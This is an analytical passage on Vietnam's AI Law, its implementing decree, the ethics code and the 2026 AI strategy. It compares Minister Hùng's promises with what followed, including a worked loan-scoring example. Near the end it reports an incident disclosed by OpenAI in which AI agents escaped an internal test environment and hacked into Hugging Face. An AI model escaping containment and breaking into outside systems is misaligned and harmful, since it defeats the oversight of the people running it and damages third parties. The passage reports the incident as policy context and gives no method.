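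Article 11 divides labelling duties between providers and deployers. The provider, which puts a system on the market or into use under its own name, must make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, and must add machine-readable marks to generated audio, images and video. Text needs no such mark, perhaps because anyone can remove one by rewriting a few sentences. The deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work, must visibly label imitations of real people or events. It must also tell the public when generated material, including text, could mislead them about what is real.

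The law requires more human control than Hùng called for. He told deputies that people must supervise important decisions, but Article 4 requires human control and the ability to intervene for every decision an AI system makes, which, taken literally, includes those of a spam filter. Article 27 is more practical. In government work, the official who uses an AI system's output remains responsible for the decision, though the article does not address whether that official has time to check the output.

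The law differs from what Hùng promised industry. His vouchers were for buying Vietnamese AI, but those in Article 25 pay for computing power, shared data, Vietnamese-language models and technical advice, and are also open to research groups with workable projects. This shifts the subsidy from buyers towards developers, which is probably an improvement given the shortage of data and computing power. The promise that the state would be the first customer was reduced to a line in Article 20 that gives AI products priority under procurement law, wherever they come from.

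Article 22 creates a National AI Development Fund, which may take risks and spend outside the yearly budget cycle. Parliament set no size for it and left out the share of NATIF that Hùng had pledged. Article 16 provides for state computing power as a public service, but it does not mention a supercomputing centre. Article 21, on controlled trials (a "sandbox"), is more specific. A company can test a system under official supervision, and officials may then count the results towards its assessment or excuse it from some duties.

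The strictest industrial provision, in Article 16, concerns sovereignty. It requires important applications in essential fields to run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister lists them. Hùng had demanded this in September, and it is now binding. However, infrastructure built by companies also counts as national, and the article doesn't exclude foreign owners or require Vietnamese chips or models.

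### A loan application under the law

If a bank buys software that scores loan applicants, the vendor is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is an "affected person", a category that includes people whose access to a service depends on AI. The vendor itself classifies the software before anyone uses it, and can ask MOST for guidance if unsure. A system is high-risk if it could do significant harm to people's lives, health, rights or lawful interests. Credit scoring might well qualify, depending largely on whether the prime minister puts it on the list of high-risk systems.

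If the software is high-risk, the vendor must document the reasons for the classification and notify MOST through an online portal. The software must then pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. The vendor may do this itself or hire a registered body, unless the prime minister has reserved such systems for outside certification. The vendor must also manage risks, maintain the quality of the training data, keep technical records and logs, and design the software so that people can intervene. The bank must use the software only for its stated purpose, protect the data and ensure its staff can intervene.

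If the software is not high-risk, most of these requirements don't apply. The medium level covers systems that could mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-made content, rather than systems that could do moderate harm. A back-office scoring program has no contact with applicants, so it would probably be low-risk. The vendor and the bank would then not have to notify anyone, and would have to give officials an explanation only if there were signs of a violation or an effect on someone's rights.

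The law gives the applicant little in either case. Article 14 provides for a general description of how a high-risk system works and a warning about its risks, but it does not entitle applicants to the reasons for their refusal or to a new decision by a person. Article 4 rules out bias and discrimination in principle, but no article requires the bank to check, for instance, whether the software rejects more women than men with the same income.

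An applicant who can prove a loss has a better chance of compensation. VietNamNet reported that the November bill treated high-risk AI as a "source of extreme danger", so providers and operators could be liable without fault. Article 29 keeps liability without fault but puts it on the deployer, in this case the bank. The bank would have to pay even if it had followed every rule, and could recover the money from the vendor only if the two had agreed to that. A small lender on a foreign vendor's standard contract probably can't negotiate such a clause, though a large bank can. Lenders that were already using such software when the law took effect have until 1 September 2027 to comply.

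### Objections and state discretion

The science committee asked who would be responsible when foreign companies supply AI across borders. The law requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact in Vietnam, and a commercial presence or authorised representative if the system needs certification. The November bill covered foreign suppliers of AI output used in Vietnam, but Article 2 of the law refers only to those taking part in AI activities in Vietnam.

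The committee had more success on internal testing. The draft of 6 October, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, exempted research and testing inside an organisation, and Hải objected that high-risk systems could cause serious accidents or security breaches there too. The enacted law has no such exemption, but the effect is limited because classification and assessment apply only when a provider is about to put a system into use. Hải's request for measures on jobs and social change achieved less. Article 27 requires public agencies that run high-impact systems to produce impact reports, but no article deals with workers whom AI replaces.

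Trần Vũ Hà Minh, an adviser at FPT Software, wanted clearer duties for developers and recognition of outside assessments, according to VietnamPlus' *Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence hoped to create enough space for AI*. The law provides for registered assessors but gives developers few duties beyond handling incidents. The article also puts the number of Vietnamese firms using AI at nearly 170,000, or 18 per cent, far below the three in four that Hùng's deputy had claimed in August. If the lower figure is right, the new rules affect fewer firms at first, but many will first encounter them as they start using AI.

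The government kept the supervisory role. By 10 December the drafters had rejected proposals for an independent national AI committee. Viet Nam News gives no reason in its account of Hùng's report. MOST therefore receives the notifications, advises companies on classification, writes the national ethics framework and promotes the industry. An independent body could have separated these roles, although its independence would have had limits in a one-party state.

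Human rights organisations already objected to officials suppressing peaceful criticism. The AI Law gives officials more room to do this, because someone has to decide which fake content endangers public order. The 10 October draft defined serious incidents as those involving deaths, injuries, serious damage to property, the environment or people's rights, or the disruption of essential services. The final law added harm to public order. If officials regarded a protest as such harm, a chatbot that helped people organise one might count as a serious incident, and officials could order its provider to suspend it.

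The law puts some limits on officials. Article 31 requires their demands for information to be necessary and proportionate, and Article 28 calls for inspection findings to be published. But in the reports of his November appearances, Hùng did not explain who would decide what threatens public order or how a company could contest that decision.

Article 1 also kept the exemption for defence, security and ciphers, but only for AI that serves no other purpose. Article 7 mentions national security and public order separately, which suggests that the law covers cameras for ordinary policing. On a strict reading, it would cover them even if the police also used them to watch dissidents, since security would not be their only purpose. MOST would have to enforce that reading against the Ministry of Public Security, whose minister outranked Hùng in the Party.

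## Promises and outcomes after the law took effect, 2026

Hùng remained minister for four months after parliament passed the AI Law. In that time he presented his ideas to Vietnam's neighbours and issued the ethics code he had promised. The new national strategy and most of the detailed rules came later, so his successor, Vũ Hải Quân, had to deliver much of what Hùng had announced.

### Last statements in office

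In January 2026 Vietnam hosted a meeting of ASEAN's digital ministers. On 14 January, the day before it opened, Minister Nguyễn Mạnh Hùng told ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, that the region would struggle to gain an advantage if it only followed others on AI. "In many places, people say AI first, but Vietnam says problem first," he said, as Bich Viet reported in *Vietnam promotes ASEAN digital cooperation* (2026). He offered Vietnam as a testing ground for the region and said the country would put its own resources into the trials.

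"Problem first" is sound advice. A hospital that starts with its long queues may find that it needs more nurses or a better booking system, and that AI would add little. But the advice fits poorly with Hùng's pledge to spend at least 30 per cent of NATIF on AI applications, because someone who starts from problems can't know in advance how many will need AI.

In his opening speech on 15 January, he again described AI as infrastructure, this time for the whole region. The next day he told Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, that Vietnam would support Singapore in leading ASEAN's work on AI, according to the People's Army Newspaper. He suggested that each member focus on one sector, possibly 5G for Vietnam.

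In February he told Minh Anh, in *Innovation breakthroughs that can elevate the nation* (2026), that science and technology laws could not go five or ten years without amendment. If necessary, he said, parliament should revise one or two key provisions every year. This would keep the AI Law current, but it weakens his earlier case for a framework law that would not need frequent amendment. Companies would have to follow changes in the law as well as in the decrees.

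His last long speech on AI was to Vietnamese technology companies. The ministry's journal printed it on 5 March as *Vietnam must change operational methods to achieve double-digit growth* (2026). He again asked for reorganisation, giving the example that AI would only speed up a process with five steps and seven signatures. He repeated that the state must be the "first and largest customer" for Vietnamese digital products. His new point was that speed is the number one competitive advantage. He said a "correct but slow" company could lose to an "imperfect but very fast" one, so the state would do fewer checks before a product's launch and more afterwards.

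This advice is reasonable for a shopping app, whose makers can correct most mistakes within days, but poor for the high-risk systems that the AI Law, by then in force for four days, required providers to assess before use. The minister also said that software was moving from programs that follow commands to "agents", which receive a goal, plan the steps and carry them out. Agents leave people fewer natural moments to intervene, while Article 4 requires that people be able to intervene in every decision. He did not explain how companies should reconcile the use of agents with this requirement.

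He also cited an International Monetary Fund warning that AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and widen inequality. His remedy was to give every person and business access to AI, with cheap tools for small firms. That helps a small shop compete with a large chain, but does much less for employees the shop replaces with software.

### The handover

On 8 April the National Assembly approved the new government's ministers, including Quân, by 481 votes to none. According to Phạm's *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister of Science and Technology*, Quân is a computer scientist who headed an AI laboratory at Ho Chi Minh City's University of Science from 2009 and later ran the national university it belongs to. He had been Hùng's senior deputy since September 2025, so he was already at MOST while it drafted the AI Law.

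At the ceremony on 9 April, Hùng thanked the staff, asked them to forgive his shortcomings and told them to work towards results that serve people and businesses. Quân called him a "captain" and hoped Hùng would keep advising the ministry. *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology* (Hoang, 2026) reports no remark on AI from either man. Hùng has spoken about AI since then, including in advice to businesses that Dân trí reported in September 2026.

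### Implementing the law

When the law took effect on 1 March, companies had neither the government's decree nor the prime minister's list of high-risk systems. Hạo Thiên reported in *Artificial Intelligence Law officially takes effect, businesses are more proactive in implementation* that Hoàng Lê Quân, a lawyer at Lexcomm, wanted clearer guidance on labelling AI content. The decree, No. 142, came into force on 1 May and the list on 15 August. The online portal through which providers must notify MOST of medium- and high-risk systems opened only on 28 August, so for almost six months companies could not follow the law's notification procedure. In early June, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins noted in *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) that the government had not announced any other formal way to submit a notification.

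The decree places fairly light demands on companies. Providers generally do not have to disclose source code, model parameters or raw training data, and the portal automatically issues an identification code once they declare a system's risk level. Many internal and office tools fall outside the medium and high levels. This approach fits Hùng's preference for checking systems after launch. But a provider that wrongly rates a system as low-risk does not have to notify anyone, so officials may learn of the mistake only after something goes wrong. In urgent cases, providers and deployers must report a serious incident within 72 hours.

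Of the 46 entries on the list of high-risk systems, 31 concern transport, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners explains in *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). The other 15 cover ethnic and religious affairs, education, healthcare, banking and the courts. The sectors do not include policing or recruitment, although the EU's AI Act treats many uses in both as high-risk. Hùng had said the prime minister would update the list in "real time", but the first version took five and a half months.

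The list covers credit scoring and automated lending that operate without independent approval by a credit officer. A bank that buys software to score loan applicants can therefore avoid the listed category by having an officer approve each loan. This follows Hùng's principle that people make the decisions. The word "independent" could rule out automatic sign-offs if inspectors apply it strictly.

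There is little evidence yet about enforcement. Listed high-risk systems that were already operating have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Those that start operating within six months of 15 August 2026 also have until 1 March 2027, so a new system can run for months before it has to comply.

### Code, computers, data and money

Of the promises Hùng made in 2025, the ethics code had the clearest result. He signed it, and MOST issued it on 10 March as Circular 05. It covers safety, human rights, bias, security and energy use, and calls for a review every three years. Conventus Law points out that the circular applies directly only to AI in public administration and public services, and that everyone else is "encouraged" to follow it, although Viet Nam News' *AI use must ensure safety, not cause harm to human life* (2026) presents its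 contents as requirements for organisations and individuals in general. The code had a partial precedent in the voluntary guidelines for AI developers that the old MOST published in 2024.

The supercomputing centre, for which Hùng had announced US$100 million in 2026 alone, is much less certain. In his February interview, he still listed high-performance computing and AI centres among the things the country needed to develop, and there is no clear evidence that the state has since chosen a site, signed a contract or spent any of the money. Two existing projects should not count as the centre. The Ministry of Public Security's National Data Center began operating on 18 August 2025, before Hùng made the promise. The "AI factory", a computing facility worth about US$200 million, is a private project by FPT and NVIDIA, although the AI Law lets private infrastructure count as national.

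Open data has also moved slowly. In March the minister promised that public data would become a "production resource" for businesses and would be accurate, clean and up to date. A decision on which datasets to prioritise for AI was still pending when Tilleke & Gibbins reviewed the rules in 2026. The database that MOST opened in August records AI systems but does not supply data to train them.

There is no clear evidence that NATIF has put 30 per cent of its money into AI, or that any small firm has received a voucher. The government's plan of 3 March requires MOST to establish the separate National AI Development Fund in 2026–2027, according to VietNamNet. JURIST's *Vietnam implements sweeping AI law* described the fund as newly established that month, but Viet Nam News's *AI ecosystem being shaped through Resolution 57* (2026) reported that the government was still considering it in July.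 These delays matter more than the late strategy does, because Vietnamese companies lacked computing power, data and money.

### The strategy of August 2026

On 5 December 2025, Hùng was still promising an updated AI strategy by the end of that year. On 23 July 2026, Quân said that Vietnam had formulated a clear strategy, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam formulates clear AI development strategy* (2026). The government approved the strategy on 28 August, eight months late, in Decision 1671, which Deputy Prime Minister Hồ Quốc Dũng signed. Viet Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) lists most of the strategy's targets, and Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Việt Nam đặt mục tiêu vào nhóm 3 Đông Nam Á* (2026) adds the target on officials' decisions.

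| Area | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI economy | About 6 per cent of GDP |
| Labour productivity in sectors using AI | 10–15 per cent higher |
| Exports of AI products and services | About US$5 billion |
| Businesses using AI | About 60 per cent |
| Officials and public employees using AI every week | 100 per cent |
| Management decisions in public agencies made with support from data and AI | 60 per cent |
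| Online public services with AI support | 100 per cent |
| Rank in AI research and development | Top three in Southeast Asia |

The first target depends on what officials count as the AI economy. Counting revenue would overstate its size, as it did with the digital sector's US$150 billion. Vietnam's GDP was a little over US$500 billion in 2025, so 6 per cent would be about US$30 billion even without growth. Exports of US$5 billion would be at most a sixth of that, so the strategy depends mainly on domestic customers, as Hùng's programme did.

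The target for businesses is more than triple the 18 per cent that VietnamPlus reported in late 2025. It is below the three in four that Hùng's deputy had claimed, which suggests the government did not rely on the deputy's figure.

The strategy keeps Hùng's idea of AI transformation almost intact. It calls for a move from applying AI to "comprehensive national transformation", with AI involved from the moment an organisation identifies a problem. But the targets for officials measure only use. An official who has a chatbot correct one letter a week would meet the weekly target without changing how the office works. A better measure would be how long citizens wait for a permit, or how often officials reverse a decision. Setting universal use as a goal also puts AI before the problem, the reverse of what Hùng told ASEAN.

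Make in Vietnam also continued. On the day it announced the strategy, MOST opened the 2026 Make in Vietnam awards, which included a category for AI products for the first time. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* (2026) reports that Vietnamese generative AI systems that meet certain conditions can also enter supervised trials with legal protection. The ranking target comes from the Party's Resolution 57, so it would probably have existed whoever was minister.

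### The call to slow AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to improve their models more slowly. He asked them to take time to build safeguards and have outside evaluators certify them, but not to stop training. OpenAI's leadership and Elon Musk also called for a slower pace, according to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *CEO Anthropic kêu gọi các công ty công nghệ kìm tốc độ* (2026). The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed working with countries such as Canada and the United Kingdom on model evaluation and early warning.

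On 30 September, MOST, by then under Quân, answered a question from Viet Nam News, which published the reply in *Science ministry responds to global call to slow AI development* (2026). The ministry's research institute, NIDiT, wrote in the reply that these messages shared the aim of continuing to use AI's benefits while improving safety and governance, and that Vietnam was already doing so through the AI Law and the ethics code. This accurately describes von der Leyen's position but omits Amodei's main point, that developers should change their pace. Better governance at the existing pace would not meet that request.

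The institute also discussed an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July. During an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. NIDiT replied that one incident does not prove that AI in general has escaped human control. That is true, but models improving faster than the safeguards around them would be reason enough to slow down.

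NIDiT's main reassurance was that, however autonomous a system becomes, "legal liability does not shift to the machine". Liability gives companies a reason to be careful and victims someone to claim against, but it cannot stop an agent that is already inside another company's computers. The incident also happened in the kind of internal testing that worried the National Assembly's science committee, so Vietnam's requirements to classify and assess a system would have applied too late.

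The reply continues the policy of October 2025, when Hùng told ministers in Ninh Bình that the task was to guide innovation, not slow it. The institute wrote of "significant new risks", which is milder than Hùng's earlier statement that AI's problems might be greater than the atomic bomb. The milder wording fits the policy better, because a government that really feared something worse than the bomb would need a much stronger reason not to slow down.

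Quân has been more restrictive than Hùng about children's use of AI. *Vietnam's science minister backs possible AI ban for younger students* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that in November he supported limiting AI for younger students, and possibly banning it, to protect their independent thinking, creativity and critical reasoning. Hùng had also said that AI must not replace human thinking, but he promised every Vietnamese person an AI assistant. The AI Law puts basic AI knowledge into the compulsory curriculum. Schools could still teach young children how AI works without letting them use it for homework, but Hùng's promise would then have to exclude them.
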